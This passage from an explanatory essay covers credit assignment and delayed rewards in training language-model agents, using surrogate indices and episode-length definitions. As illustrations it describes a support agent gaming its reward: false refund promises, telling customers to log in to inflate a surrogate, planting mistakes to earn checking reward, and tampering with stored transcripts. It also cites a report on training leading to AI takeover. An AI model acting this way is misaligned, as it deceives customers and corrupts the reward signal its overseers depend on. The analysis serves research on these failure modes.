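Many language-model developers use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which runs the model several times on the same task and uses the average reward as a baseline. If success earns 1, failure earns 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's number, so, as Zhang notes, a decisive choice of tool gets the same credit as a trivial bit of formatting.

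A single baseline for a whole attempt also becomes less accurate as the attempt goes on. Jiang and colleagues show that a poor baseline adds variance in proportion to the square of its error, and that it can be worse than no baseline. Suppose a customer mentions in her second message that she has already signed up with a rival, and her chance of renewing drops to 5%. The ideal baseline for the agent's next reply is then about 0.05. The general average of 0.8 is off by 0.75, while using no baseline is the same as using 0, which is off by only 0.05. The variance of the update for that reply is about twelve times as large with the general average as with no baseline.

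Even an ideal baseline leaves the noise that arises after the action. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) splits the variance of a policy-gradient estimate into three parts, which come from randomness in the states the agent visits, the action it chooses, and everything that happens afterwards. A baseline reduces only the part from the choice of action. In the paper's experiments training a simulated humanoid robot on full returns, later events contributed much more variance than the choice of action would with an ideal baseline. In the retention example, a baseline of 0.8 cuts the average squared multiplier from 0.8 to 0.16, and the remaining 0.16 reflects how unpredictable the customers are.

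A critic can reduce this later noise. It is a learned estimate of future reward, and it lets the developer give an action credit for the change in the forecast:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

V(s) is the reward the critic forecasts from state s. Suppose the critic forecasts a 74% chance of renewal before the agent finds a billing error and 88% afterwards. With no immediate reward and no discounting, the reply that found the error gets a credit of +0.14. That credit is the same whether or not the customer later loses her job, so that noise no longer affects the update directly, but the critic's errors do. Tucker and colleagues describe this as trading variance for bias. Many methods let the developer choose a balance between the two by combining forecasts with real returns.

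The critic has to learn from the same late renewals. Jiang and colleagues report that PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a common method that uses a critic, is more stable than GRPO on long tasks but learns more slowly because its critic needs time to become useful. If a phrase adds half a point to retention, the critic will have difficulty learning this from fewer customers than the sample-size rule requires, unless the phrase resembles others whose effects it has already learned. A critic that forecasts renewals from transcripts also works much like a surrogate, an early measurement used in place of a late one.

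### Moving the reward to earlier steps

*RUDDER* (2018) introduced a related method called return redistribution. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) sets out how it works. A model learns to predict the final return from every partial trajectory, so it makes a new prediction after each step. The change in the prediction becomes the reward for that step, and the agent trains on these rewards instead of the single late one. For the support agent, the result might look like this:

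| Point in the conversation | Predicted chance of renewal | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's complaint | 80% | – |
| Reply 1 asks for the account number | 80% | 0 |
| Reply 2 asks for it again | 74% | −0.06 |
| Reply 3 finds the billing error | 88% | +0.14 |
| Reply 4 promises a refund | 90% | +0.02 |
| Replies 5 and 6 close the chat | 90% | 0 |

The rewards add up to 0.10, the difference between the first prediction and the last. If one reply raises the prediction and a later reply lowers it by the same amount, the two changes therefore add nothing to the total.

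In a game, the last prediction can match the real return because the final position determines the score, but a transcript doesn't determine whether a customer will renew. If this customer cancels after a last prediction of 90%, the return is 0, and no reply accounts for the difference of −0.90. If the company spreads that difference over the six replies, it brings back the noise from events outside the conversation. If the company leaves it out, the agent trains only on predictions from the transcript, and the customer's decision affects the agent only by improving the predictor for later conversations.

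### Turn-level credit for language agents

Recent methods for language agents apply similar ideas to each turn, such as a single tool call. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to search for answers to difficult questions. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model computes the probability of the known correct answer, given everything the agent has gathered so far. The method converts this probability into a distance from the answer, and a call that halves the distance earns a reward of log 2, or about 0.69. A call that adds nothing earns about zero, and one that makes the answer less likely earns a negative reward. A search may help only because the agent later opens one of the results, so each call also gets a share of the progress over the next few calls. The training still rewards a correct final answer.

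On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of searching a fixed collection of documents, this training raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 7.2 to 35.6 and that of a 30-billion-parameter model from 8.4 to 42.6. The comparison is with models that had no reinforcement learning, so turn-level credit accounts for only part of the gains. The method also requires knowing the right answer during training. The company has no correct answer against which to measure the support agent's progress during a conversation.

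*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests more cleanly whether it matters which step gets the credit. Its agents attempt each household task eight times in a simulation called ALFWorld, taking up to 50 steps per attempt. The method, GACA, combines GRPO's credit for a whole attempt with credit for single steps, which it calculates by comparing what followed when different attempts reached the same observation. It relies more on the step-level credit where the model had given its response a relatively low probability.

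A model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded on 96.88% of tasks with GACA, 93.05% with the best fixed mixture and 85.94% with credit for whole attempts alone. Shuffling GACA's scores among the steps of each attempt lowered success to 88.54%. This is good evidence that the placement of credit matters, because shuffling changed only which steps the scores applied to. But the 96.88% comes from the best checkpoint of a single training run, so some of the differences may be luck.

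*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) uses hindsight instead. After an attempt ends, the method calculates the probability the model assigns to each of its actions with and without the final outcome in the context, and gives more weight to actions that the outcome makes more probable. This reached 96.35% on ALFWorld with a model of the same size, 5.47 points above the published result for an earlier step-level method. Chakrabarti and Indurthi state that these weights represent "retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution". For example, an apology can gain weight because the customer later renewed, even if the customer would have renewed without it.

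### What would have happened otherwise

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses a small task to test whether credit-assignment methods can distinguish skill from luck. An agent's first action sends it down one of two branches. On one branch, its last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the other, a fair coin does, so the last action deserves no credit even when the reward is 1. None of the established methods it tested, including RUDDER, gave every action the right credit.

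Their own method replays a trajectory with some of the actions changed. It keeps the original random events wherever the replay reaches the same situation and takes the same action, and draws new ones elsewhere. It then divides the change in reward among the actions with Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages each participant's contribution over all possible combinations of the others. The method worked in small simulated problems where earlier methods learned slowly or failed. To use it on customers, a company would need an accurate simulation of them, but people are hard to simulate, which is why Cursor trains with real users.

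Zhang describes when a comparison measures what an action caused. The developer has to restore the exact situation before the action, run both the action and an alternative from there, and apply the same rules to everything that follows. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of the action's effect under those rules. For a coding task, a developer can often do this by restoring a saved copy of the machine. GRPO compares whole attempts, so it only requires that each attempt start from the same task.

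Without a reset or strong assumptions, it may be impossible to tell from records whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with an abstract example that can be adapted to the support agent. Suppose the agent offers a follow-up call to exactly those customers whose account screen shows repeated complaints. They make up half of all customers, the saved transcripts omit the screen, and every customer renews. Perhaps the repeat complainers would have left without a call, and the others would have stayed either way. Calling everyone would then give a retention rate 50 percentage points higher than calling nobody. Or perhaps the repeat complainers would have stayed anyway, and the others would have left if called because they found it intrusive. Calling everyone would then give a rate 50 points lower. Both cases produce the same transcripts and renewals, so collecting more of them wouldn't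 show which one is true.

The company can have the model write eight replies to a customer's complaint, but it can send only one, so it never learns whether she would have renewed after any of the other seven. Comparing her with similar customers helps, but two people whose transcripts look the same may differ in ways the company can't see.

Randomized control groups solve part of the problem. If the company chooses at random which customers get a refund, the two groups will differ only by chance in everything else, including things the transcripts omit, so the difference in retention estimates the refund's average effect. The company can compare two versions of the whole agent in the same way, which is easier than testing single replies because all the changes between the versions contribute to one difference. To detect an improvement of half a point, it needs the 102,000 customers per group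 mentioned earlier. But because the result is an average over customers, it doesn't show whether the refund kept a particular customer, or how much each changed decision contributed to a better version's success.

The laboratory has fewer options when its experiment is unique. With enough material, technicians could run both the proposal the agent chose and one it rejected. That would roughly double the cost and produce only one result per proposal, too few to tell a better idea from a lucky run.

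## Ways to train on long-term results without waiting for them

A controlled trial can show whether a new version of the support agent keeps more customers, but the result still takes 90 days. To train sooner, the company needs a substitute for that result. It could use an early measurement that predicts renewal, a critic's estimate of the months ahead, a simulation of those months, or past events whose outcomes are already known.

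### Surrogates

Cancer researchers who want to know whether a drug prolongs life often look first at whether it shrinks tumours, using tumour size as a surrogate for survival. One early measurement rarely captures everything that matters later, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several into a single forecast of the long-term outcome.

The method needs two sets of data. Historical records contain the early measurements S, background facts about each person X, and the late outcome Y. A recent experiment contains the actions, the background facts and the early measurements, but no late outcomes yet. The developer fits a model to the historical records that predicts the late outcome,

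index = E[Y | S, X]

and applies it to the people in the experiment. The predictions then take the place of the missing outcomes.

Suppose 90% of customers who logged in during the week after a chat went on to renew, compared with 60% of those who didn't. On day 7, the company can give each new conversation a reward of 0.9 if the customer has logged in and 0.6 if not. If a new version of the agent raises the share of customers who log in from 70% to 80%, the average reward rises from 0.81 to 0.84, and the company credits the new version with a three-percentage-point increase in renewals.

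The index is also less noisy than the outcome, with a variance in this example of about 0.019, compared with about 0.154 for actual renewals. By the sample-size rule used earlier, detecting a three-point effect takes about 340 customers per group with the index and about 2,700 with actual renewals. In the 2019 version of their paper, Athey and colleagues applied the method to a job-training experiment in California. They found that employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from using the nine-year outcome directly.

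These gains depend on three conditions, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states formally. The experiment must assign actions in a way that is unrelated to how people would have fared anyway, given their background. Randomization takes care of that. The second condition, surrogacy, is the demanding one:

A ⊥ Y | S, X

Here A is the action, and the symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Once the company knows a customer's background and early measurements, also knowing which action the agent took must not help it predict whether she will renew. The most natural way to meet this condition is for the action to affect renewal only through the early measurements. The third condition, comparability, requires early measurements to predict the late outcome in the experiment just as they did in the historical records.

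### Discounts at a newspaper

The closest published case to the support agent comes from *The Boston Globe*, which wanted to know which digital subscribers to offer a discount. Yang, Eckles and colleagues ran two experiments there (*Targeting for long-term outcomes*, 2020). The first, in August 2018, included about 45,000 subscribers and cut the price for 806 of them from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. The early measurements were each subscriber's payments over six months and the number of articles they read in each of the website's 20 most visited sections. A model fitted to older records used these to forecast three years' revenue.

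The researchers then used the forecasts to train a policy that offered the discount based on a subscriber's characteristics. It would have offered it to 21% of subscribers and raised three-year revenue by a forecast $40 per subscriber, with a 95% confidence interval from $10 to $75. The second experiment, in July 2019, included about 95,000 people and tested six treatments, including a gift card and a thank-you email. A policy trained on its results had a forecast gain of $30 per subscriber, with an interval from $12 to $50. It assigned the thank-you email alone to a quarter of subscribers.

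After 18 months, Yang and colleagues could compare the first experiment's forecasts with real revenue. They trained one policy on the index and another on 18-month revenue. The index policy earned $8 less per subscriber, but the interval for the difference ran from $24 less to $5 more, so neither policy was detectably better. The two policies made the same choice for 72% of subscribers. A policy trained directly on early revenue, without the step that predicts later revenue, didn't detectably beat offering no discounts.

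The index also failed when it used only the first month's data. The discount lasted eight weeks, so the first month's data couldn't include people's reactions to the price going back up. An early measurement has to be taken after the action's main effects have begun.

This is encouraging evidence that a company can use forecasts to train a policy for long-term retention. But the reported total gain of $4–5 million is based on projected three-year revenue, and the validation covers half that period and one kind of action, a price cut. Yang and colleagues warn that results could differ for other kinds of action. That warning applies to a support agent, which can write almost anything.

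They show mathematically that a policy can choose correctly if it ranks the available actions correctly for each kind of customer, even when the index gets the size of an effect wrong. If a refund adds four points to retention and the index credits it with two, the policy still chooses the refund over doing nothing.

### When the early signal points the wrong way

Online platforms have tested surrogates more than anyone else. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most of whom thought that changes rarely help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. The paper cites an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments, in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making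 Tool* (2023), which examines surrogates on 200 Netflix tests, concludes that shorter experiments are probably worth the loss in reliability because a company can run more of them.

But the exceptions matter because some of them involve content that attracts attention without satisfying people. Facebook turned off several quality filters for a random group of users. Turning off the filters against clickbait and pages full of advertisements had the largest effect. After one month these users saw about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users. When Facebook sent some users only its most relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year.

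Confounding can produce the same kind of error. Suppose committed customers log in and also renew, but logging in doesn't cause anyone to renew. The historical records still show renewal rates of 90% and 60%, so an agent that persuades more people to log in appears to improve retention when it doesn't. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that this sort of confounding makes the index overestimate long-term effects. If the action also does harm that the early measurements miss, engagement can rise while retention falls, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, several standard methods for removing confounding from historical data gave biased estimates of long-run effects, sometimes with the wrong sign.

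Comparability fails when someone starts optimizing for the early measurement. One workshop participant described a platform where engagement after seven days had predicted engagement after 60. A team could then send users a notification every seven days, which would raise seven-day engagement without the usual effect on 60-day engagement. The support agent could similarly raise its early measurement by telling every customer to log in and check the status of their refund.

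Training makes this failure more likely than ordinary product testing does. A product team tests changes that it has some other reason to believe in, whereas a training algorithm reinforces anything that raises the index. The 95% agreement at Netflix is therefore weak evidence of what would happen after thousands of updates against a surrogate. The index's small standard errors don't protect against this failure, because they are calculated as if the assumptions were true. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company can't validate a surrogate without running at least some long experiments, and that even a few are very valuable.

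The simplest surrogate is an early version of the outcome, such as whether the customer still subscribes after two weeks. The workshop participants found this generally hard to improve on. But it works poorly for subscriptions that renew every 30 days, because a customer who has decided to leave may look like any other until her renewal date.

### Forecasts that improve day by day

The index at the *Globe* produced one forecast after six months. Spotify, the audio streaming service, needed to start forecasting within days. It wants to recommend podcasts that people will keep listening to, which it measures by counting the days a user listens to a show in the 60 days after first trying it. No user has a complete 60-day record for a show released last week.

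*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among several options and learns only about the ones it chooses. Each listener's record has one entry per day for 60 days, 1 if she listened and 0 if she didn't, and the reward is the sum of the entries. The reward becomes more predictable every day as new entries arrive.

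A Bayesian filter does the predicting. It starts from older shows, whose complete records reveal the typical listening pattern, how much shows differ, and how strongly a show's early days predict its later ones. For a new show, it begins with the typical pattern and a range of uncertainty, then revises both as daily entries come in. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in *Impatient Bandits*, an earlier version of the work, give the general formula. With one early and one late measurement it reduces to

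new forecast = old forecast + [c / (s² + v/n)] × (early average − expected early average)

Here c is the covariance between early and late listening across past shows, s² is the variance of early listening across shows, v is the variance between listeners of the same show, and n is the number of listeners so far.

Suppose that 20% of a typical show's listeners return on day 5 and 10% on day 50. Across shows, each rate has a standard deviation of five percentage points, and the correlation between them is 0.8. If 30% of a new show's first 100 listeners return on day 5, the filter raises its forecast for day 50 from 10% to about 15%. If the 30% comes from only ten listeners, the forecast rises to about 11%, because chance could easily explain the difference from the average of 20%. If early listening had never predicted late listening, the correlation would be 0 and the forecast would stay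 at 10%.

The algorithm then uses Thompson sampling to choose what to recommend. It draws one random value for each show from that show's current range of plausible rewards and recommends the show with the highest draw. A show with a mediocre forecast but a wide range still gets recommended sometimes, and each recommendation brings new data that narrows the range. If the algorithm always picked the show with the highest forecast, a good show with an unlucky start might never get another chance. The randomness also helps when results are delayed, because without it every user would get the same show until new results came in.

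Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the algorithm's regret, which is the reward it loses by not always recommending the best show:

regret on day t ≤ e^(−V(t)) × (bound when learning only from complete rewards) + rounding error

V(t) measures how much information the partial records add about a show's true reward. If they add nothing, V(t) is 0 and the algorithm does no better than one that waits 60 days. When V(t) is 0.7, the bound falls by half. The proof assumes that listening follows a normal distribution and that the filter's prior is correct.

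### The results at Spotify

The researchers first ran simulations with real listening records. They fitted the filter to 200 shows from late 2021 and checked its forecasts on another 200 from early 2022. The data contained 8.77 million records covering 26 million listening days, or about three days per listener including the first. Ten days of data were enough for fairly accurate predictions.

In the main simulation, each algorithm had to find the best of 200 shows. One waited for complete 60-day rewards, and its losses slowed only after day 60. Another used whether the listener came back the next day, and it kept accumulating losses at a substantial rate. The filter's losses were only slightly higher than those of a hypothetical algorithm that received the full 60 days of data immediately. When the researchers replaced the filter's starting beliefs, which came from past records, with uninformative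 ones, it did about as badly as the algorithm that waited. Most of the filter's advantage therefore came from those records, which it needed to predict long-term results from a listener's early activity.

Another simulation kept 60 shows available and replaced the oldest every day. Each show was gone by the time its first 60-day reward arrived, so an algorithm that waited for that reward could never use what it learned about that show. The filter lost less than half as much as either the waiting algorithm or the one that used next-day returns.

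Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test on hundreds of millions of users. The test changed the order of shows on a shelf of the app's home page that recommends podcasts the user hasn't tried. Both versions ranked shows by

P(the user tries the show if she sees it) × E[days of listening in the next 60, if she tries it]

The two versions differed only in how they estimated the second factor. The control version learned it from people who had tried a show at least 60 days earlier, and gave newer shows a fixed default. The treatment version used the filter's forecasts.

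| Measure, per recommendation seen | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Users who tried the show | up nearly 30% | down slightly |
| Days of listening within 60 days | up over 50% | up 7% |
| Minutes of listening within 60 days | up over 50% | up over 10% |

The number of recommendations that users saw fell by only 0.02% overall and rose by only 2.15% for recent shows, so the gains came from choosing better shows rather than showing more of them. The gains are very large for a test of this kind, and they were measured from actual listening over 60 days rather than from the filter's forecast. Spotify later extended the method to podcast recommendations for all its users.

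Both versions in the A/B test ranked shows by their best estimates, without Thompson sampling or any other deliberate exploration. The test therefore supports the filter but not the complete algorithm from the simulations.

Unlike an ordinary surrogate, the filter doesn't need early listening to capture a show's whole effect. It treats early listening as imperfect evidence of the final outcome, and by day 60 the real outcome has replaced the last of the forecast. If people listen to a show eagerly for a week and then lose interest, the filter will overestimate the show only for a while. The filter works because thousands of people try the same show and it can pool their records. But the support agent rarely writes the same reply twice, so its company would need a model to identify similar replies, and that model's errors would add to the filter's.

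### Critics that fill in the unseen future

A critic, introduced earlier as a way to reduce noise, can also shorten the wait through bootstrapping, which means training one estimate towards another instead of towards the final outcome. After each step, training moves the critic's previous forecast towards the reward just received plus the critic's forecast from the new state.

Suppose the company checks once a month whether each customer is content, wavering or gone. Of the content customers, 95% are still content a month later, 4% are wavering and 1% have cancelled. Of the wavering ones, 40% become content, 40% keep wavering and 20% cancel. The reward is 1 if the customer still subscribes after three months. A critic can work backwards from the end:

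| Months remaining | Forecast if content | Forecast if wavering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 97.3% | 71.6% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 67.5% |

For example, a content customer with two months remaining has a forecast of 0.95 × 99% + 0.04 × 80%, or about 97.3%. The company can fill in this table from just one month of records, provided that customers behave alike at every stage, because it can combine many customers' single months into a three-month forecast. It can then give a conversation that turns a wavering customer into a content one a credit of about +0.28, as soon as it can tell whether she is wavering or content.

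The result is only as good as the description of the state. Suppose the agent calms a customer by promising a refund that will never arrive. She is now content, so the critic gives her the same 95.3% chance of staying as any other content customer. In the second month she finds out and cancels. If the description doesn't include promises, the critic can't learn that the promise led to her cancellation and can only lower its forecast for all content customers. If one in ten of them is waiting for such a refund, and only 55% of those will stay, the forecast settles at about 91%. The false promise still earns the same credit as an honest solution, about +0.24.

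The critic thus depends on something like the surrogacy condition, since the action's whole effect on the future has to pass through the state. Sigerson and colleagues mention this chain structure as one way to project the effects of a permanent change. Ordinary surrogates are a poor fit for such a change because it keeps acting after the test ends.

Errors also add up along the chain. If content customers actually cancel at 2% a month rather than 1%, with correspondingly fewer staying content, the three-month forecast is too high by almost three points. An agent trained on the critic's forecasts will also move towards whatever states the critic rates too highly. The company can limit this by waiting for a month or two of real events before using the critic's forecast, though it then saves less time.

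### Simulated hindsight

A customer who rates a chat as it closes is predicting how things will turn out. If she has been told that her refund is on its way, her rating reflects her expectation that it will arrive. An agent can therefore earn a better rating by raising her expectations, whether or not it solves the problem.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which the evaluator sees a plausible outcome before giving a rating. The model advises a user, who acts on the advice. A simulation then produces what happens next, and the evaluator uses that outcome to rate the conversation. The ratings train the model in the usual way, and the whole process takes minutes.

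The researchers tested the method on AI advisers that help people shop, choose a restaurant or pick an online course. In the shopping case, an adviser trained on immediate ratings can learn to suggest that a product has a feature it lacks. With hindsight ratings, the buyer discovers that the feature is missing before she rates the adviser. Models trained on hindsight ratings served users better than those trained on immediate ones, including in evaluations with human participants. The paper's theoretical analysis indicates that simulated outcomes can help even when the AI system's own model of the world generates them.

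Shopping is a favourable case because the developer can look up whether a product has the feature. For the support agent, the simulation would have to include the billing department sometimes forgetting refunds. If every promised refund arrives in the simulation, the simulated customer is as pleased after three months as she was on the first day, and the false promise keeps its high rating. The developer could eventually find this mistake by comparing the simulation with real outcomes, but this kind of training doesn't otherwise use them. Cursor trains with real users to avoid similar simulation errors. The laboratory agent is a harder case still, because a simulation that could reliably predict a new experiment's result would make much of the experiment unnecessary.

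### Past events with known outcomes

The remaining substitute relies on waiting that is already over. A developer takes a question from last year, such as whether a central bank would cut interest rates by June, and gives the model only information from before the answer was known. The model states a probability p, and the developer scores it at once against the recorded outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A common reward is

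R = −(p − y)²

Using the negative squared error of a forecast as the reward encourages honest probabilities. If a model answers p and the event's true probability given the available information is q, the expected reward is −[q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²], which is highest when p = q. With q = 0.7, a model that answers 70% gets −0.21 on average, while one that answers 100% gets −0.30.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way, using prediction-market questions and news headlines. It roughly matched the accuracy of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and was better calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it gave were closer to how often the events happened.

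The same design could teach a model to judge research. A developer could show it two papers from the same field and month, and reward it for picking the one that later received more citations. Citations take years to accumulate, but the counts for old papers are already available. Matching the pairs by field and date would stop the model from scoring well just by picking the older paper or the one from the larger field.

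The main practical danger is that the outcome leaks to the model. If the model's original training data includes reports of what happened, it can recall the answer instead of forecasting it. News pages that editors updated after the event can also reveal the answer. Even without leaks, the model learns patterns from the past that may no longer hold.

Training on old outcomes works for forecasts because the forecast doesn't affect the event. A central bank's past decision, for example, is the same whatever the model now forecasts. A single recorded outcome can therefore be used to score any number of forecasts. If GRPO samples eight forecasts for one question, that outcome gives the correct reward for each.

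For actions, however, historical records don't always show what would have happened. Suppose the company's records show that a human employee refunded a customer and the customer stayed. The company can use this record to reward a model that proposes the same refund, subject to the confounding discussed earlier. If the model instead proposes a smaller refund and a phone call, the records don't show what the customer would have done. Reweighting the records helps only where staff sometimes did what the model now proposes. Otherwise, historical outcomes can be used to score an action directly only if the action would not have changed them. For example, a small purchase of a heavily traded share would barely have affected its price.

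A developer might try to get round this by using forecasts as the reward. The laboratory could train a model to predict which old experiments worked, then reward its agent for proposals with a high predicted probability of success. This removes the six-week wait, but the forecast is now a surrogate for the real result. The agent can learn to write proposals that resemble past successes, and the old outcomes don't show whether its new proposals would work. Rewards based on human experts' judgments of an idea's long-run prospects are also surrogates.

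### The substitutes compared

The last column of the table shows how, if at all, an action's real delayed consequences can still affect training, which is relevant to the length of the incentivized episode.

| Substitute | Delay avoided | Error introduced | Does training observe the action's own late consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate index | Everything after the early measurements; at the *Globe*, all but six months of a three-year wait | Effects that bypass the early measurements, confounding, and links that break once the agent aims at them | Only if the developer later collects the outcomes and refits the index |
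| Spotify's filter | Most of the 60 days at first, less as the days pass | New shows that don't follow the pattern of old ones | Yes, up to day 60 |
| Critic with bootstrapping | Everything after the next observed state | Missing facts in the state, and mistakes that add up along the chain | Indirectly, if later outcomes update the critic |
| Simulated hindsight | All of it | Anything the simulation omits or gets wrong | No |
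| Resolved past events | All of it | Leaked answers, outdated patterns, and no score for actions that nobody took | No; a forecast has no effect on the event it predicts |

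## Where an episode ends when the reward comes late

Suppose two companies train support agents on the same three-minute conversations. One gives the reward on day 7 if the customer has logged in by then, and the other gives it on day 90 if the customer still subscribes. Training punishes a model for ignoring what happens within a certain period after it acts, and this period is called the incentivized episode. It seems to last a week at the first company and three months at the second. Its length is less obvious when a company revises its rewards, when customers affect one another, or when training never ends.

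### A test for each moment

Carlsmith defines the episode causally, so whether a later time t belongs to it depends on whether different events at t would have changed any training update.

A time t belongs to an action's episode only if the action can affect events at t and those events can affect how training adjusts the probability of that same action. The first condition excludes events the agent had no influence over, such as a customer losing her job on day 60, even if she then cancels and this changes an update. The second excludes effects that change only the updates to other actions. If a long conversation on Monday makes Tuesday's customers wait, Tuesday's rewards fall, but those rewards adjust only the replies the agent gave on Tuesday. In the policy-gradient formula, the test is whether the action can change its own multiplier R − b, the reward minus the baseline, through something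 that happens at t.

Suppose the support agent promises a refund that never arrives, and the customer cancels on day 40. R drops from 1 to 0 and the multiplier from +0.2 to −0.8, so day 40 is inside the episode. A cancellation on day 91 has no effect, so the agent could raise its reward by giving away free months that run out that day. Earlier days matter only if they affect whether the customer is subscribed on day 90. The agent gets the same reward for a customer who leaves on day 20 and returns on day 85 as for one who never leaves. If the reward were the customer's total payments, the absence would lower it.

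The laboratory agent's episode ends after six weeks, when the result comes in. If residue from the experiment spoils another group's samples in week eight, the damage does not affect any training update.

### Three definitions compared

Carlsmith defines an episode as a stretch of time. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research about models that pursue whatever training selects for, defines it as the set of actions that share reward with the current action. The reader's comment under Carlsmith's forum post defines it as roughly the smallest unbroken region of time and space that contains all the causal paths between actions and rewards.

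Under Carlsmith's definition, the support agent's episode lasts 90 days. Under Redwood Research's, it contains six replies, all sent within three minutes. The commenter's region also includes things outside the chat, such as the billing department. These answers are compatible because they measure, respectively, how far ahead consequences count, how many actions work towards the same reward, and which parts of the world the reward depends on.

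The definitions differ less obviously in the earlier case, where transcripts wait 90 days for a grader. The customer's later decisions no longer affect the reward, but the stored transcript and the grader still lie between the action and the reward, so the commenter's region covers all 90 days. Strictly, the causal test agrees, because altering the transcript on day 60 would change the score, and a model able to arrange this would gain by it. A single length in days hides the fact that the episode is short for the customer's decisions but lasts the full 90 days for tampering with the record.

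Redwood Research gives the example of an agent that does some work and then checks it for mistakes, with a separate reward for the checking. Both parts may appear in one transcript, but under its definition they are different episodes because they don't share a reward. Under the commenter's wording they are one episode, because careless work leaves more mistakes to find and so affects the reward for checking. Under the causal test, whether they are one episode depends on how the code applies the rewards. The agent has an incentive to plant mistakes if the developer adds the two rewards and applies the total to the whole transcript, but not if the developer applies the checking reward only to the checking.

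An episode is also harder to define when rewards arrive at several points. If the company gives reward for each helpful reply and again for the renewal, the sixth reply gets no credit for the first five rewards. Redwood Research notes that "reward on the episode" then has no clear meaning. Carlsmith's definition handles multiple rewards better because it starts from the time of each action, so every reply has its own episode. The problem doesn't arise when the only reward comes at the end.

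### Revised rewards

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, a 2022 report on how AI training could end in a takeover, describes a hypothetical company that trains one powerful model on many tasks with human feedback. In the discussion that followed, two readers speculated about when such a company would compute rewards. One argued that even if a typical episode lasted an hour, the company would by default compute them as long afterwards as possible, because this would improve the model's long-range planning. Rather than wait, it could give its best guess at once and keep editing the reward as new information came in. The other reader expected a company in a race to prefer training that it could do quickly, and doubted that such editing was anywhere near the default.

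If a company does revise its rewards, the causal test clearly determines the episode's length. When the customer who rated her chat 0.9 cancels on day 90, the correction of −0.9 is an update that responds to her cancellation and adjusts the original replies, so the episode lasts 90 days. A further revision after a year would extend it to a year. The company doesn't have to edit the recorded reward, because, as the commenter pointed out, making the action less likely in that situation has functionally the same effect.

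The test has only a yes-or-no answer, but the pressure can be strong or weak, so an episode can be a year long even when nearly all of its pressure comes from the first day. Suppose a false promise earns a rating of 0.9 and an honest answer 0.6, and that within the year all the customers who got the false promise cancel and all the others stay. After a year, the company corrects a randomly chosen 2% of the rewards, to 0 if the customer cancelled and 1 if the customer stayed. The false promise still earns 0.88 on average and the honest answer 0.61, so training favours the false promise. The company would have to correct about 23% of the rewards before the honest answer earned more on average.

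### Forecasts in place of outcomes

Carlsmith imagines a supervisor who sees an action, predicts how many gold coins it will lead to, and rewards it before any coins appear. If the predictions were perfect, the updates would be the same as if the supervisor had counted the coins first. He still places the coins outside the incentivized episode, because the coins themselves don't affect the update. He points out that a developer might therefore use forecasts to train a model to pursue distant results with a fairly short episode.

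By this rule, if a company rewards log-ins on day 7, the episode lasts seven days, even if log-ins predict renewal well. A customer's refund that fails to arrive on day 40 can't affect the update, which has already happened. Using a critic's forecast has the same effect, because the episode ends with the last real event used in the forecast.

It is harder to say where the episode ends if the company later checks its forecasts against real renewals. Suppose the agent learns to tell every customer to log in, and the renewal rate among those who do is 75%, down from 90% in the old records. When the company refits its index, the reward for a log-in falls from 0.9 to 0.75. The rewards for the original conversations don't change, but what those customers did on day 90 has reduced the reward for giving later customers the same instruction.

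Carlsmith's definition doesn't settle whether this counts. It does if the test is applied to a habit instead of a single reply, since training has discouraged the habit because of what it led to 90 days later. But training applies this pressure only to consequences that the index can distinguish. If false promises lead to cancellations without changing who logs in, the refitted index lowers the reward by the same amount for every conversation followed by a log-in, whether it contained an honest answer or a false promise.

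### Shared queues, shared rewards and shared notes

An effect can also fall outside the episode because it happens to someone else. In the earlier example, the support agent could move one customer up the queue for a specialist, which would make another customer wait longer. If the reward for each conversation depends only on whether that conversation's customer renews, the second customer's cancellation never lowers the reward for the reply that delayed her, even if she cancels the same afternoon.

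The company could instead reward all of a region's conversations with that region's retention on 1 July. The delayed customer's cancellation would then lower the reward for the reply that delayed her. All the region's conversations would also form one episode under Redwood Research's definition, which explicitly allows the work in many transcripts to determine a shared reward. Under Carlsmith's definition, a conversation in April would have a longer episode than one in June. But because thousands of conversations would share one reward, the credit for each would be extremely noisy.

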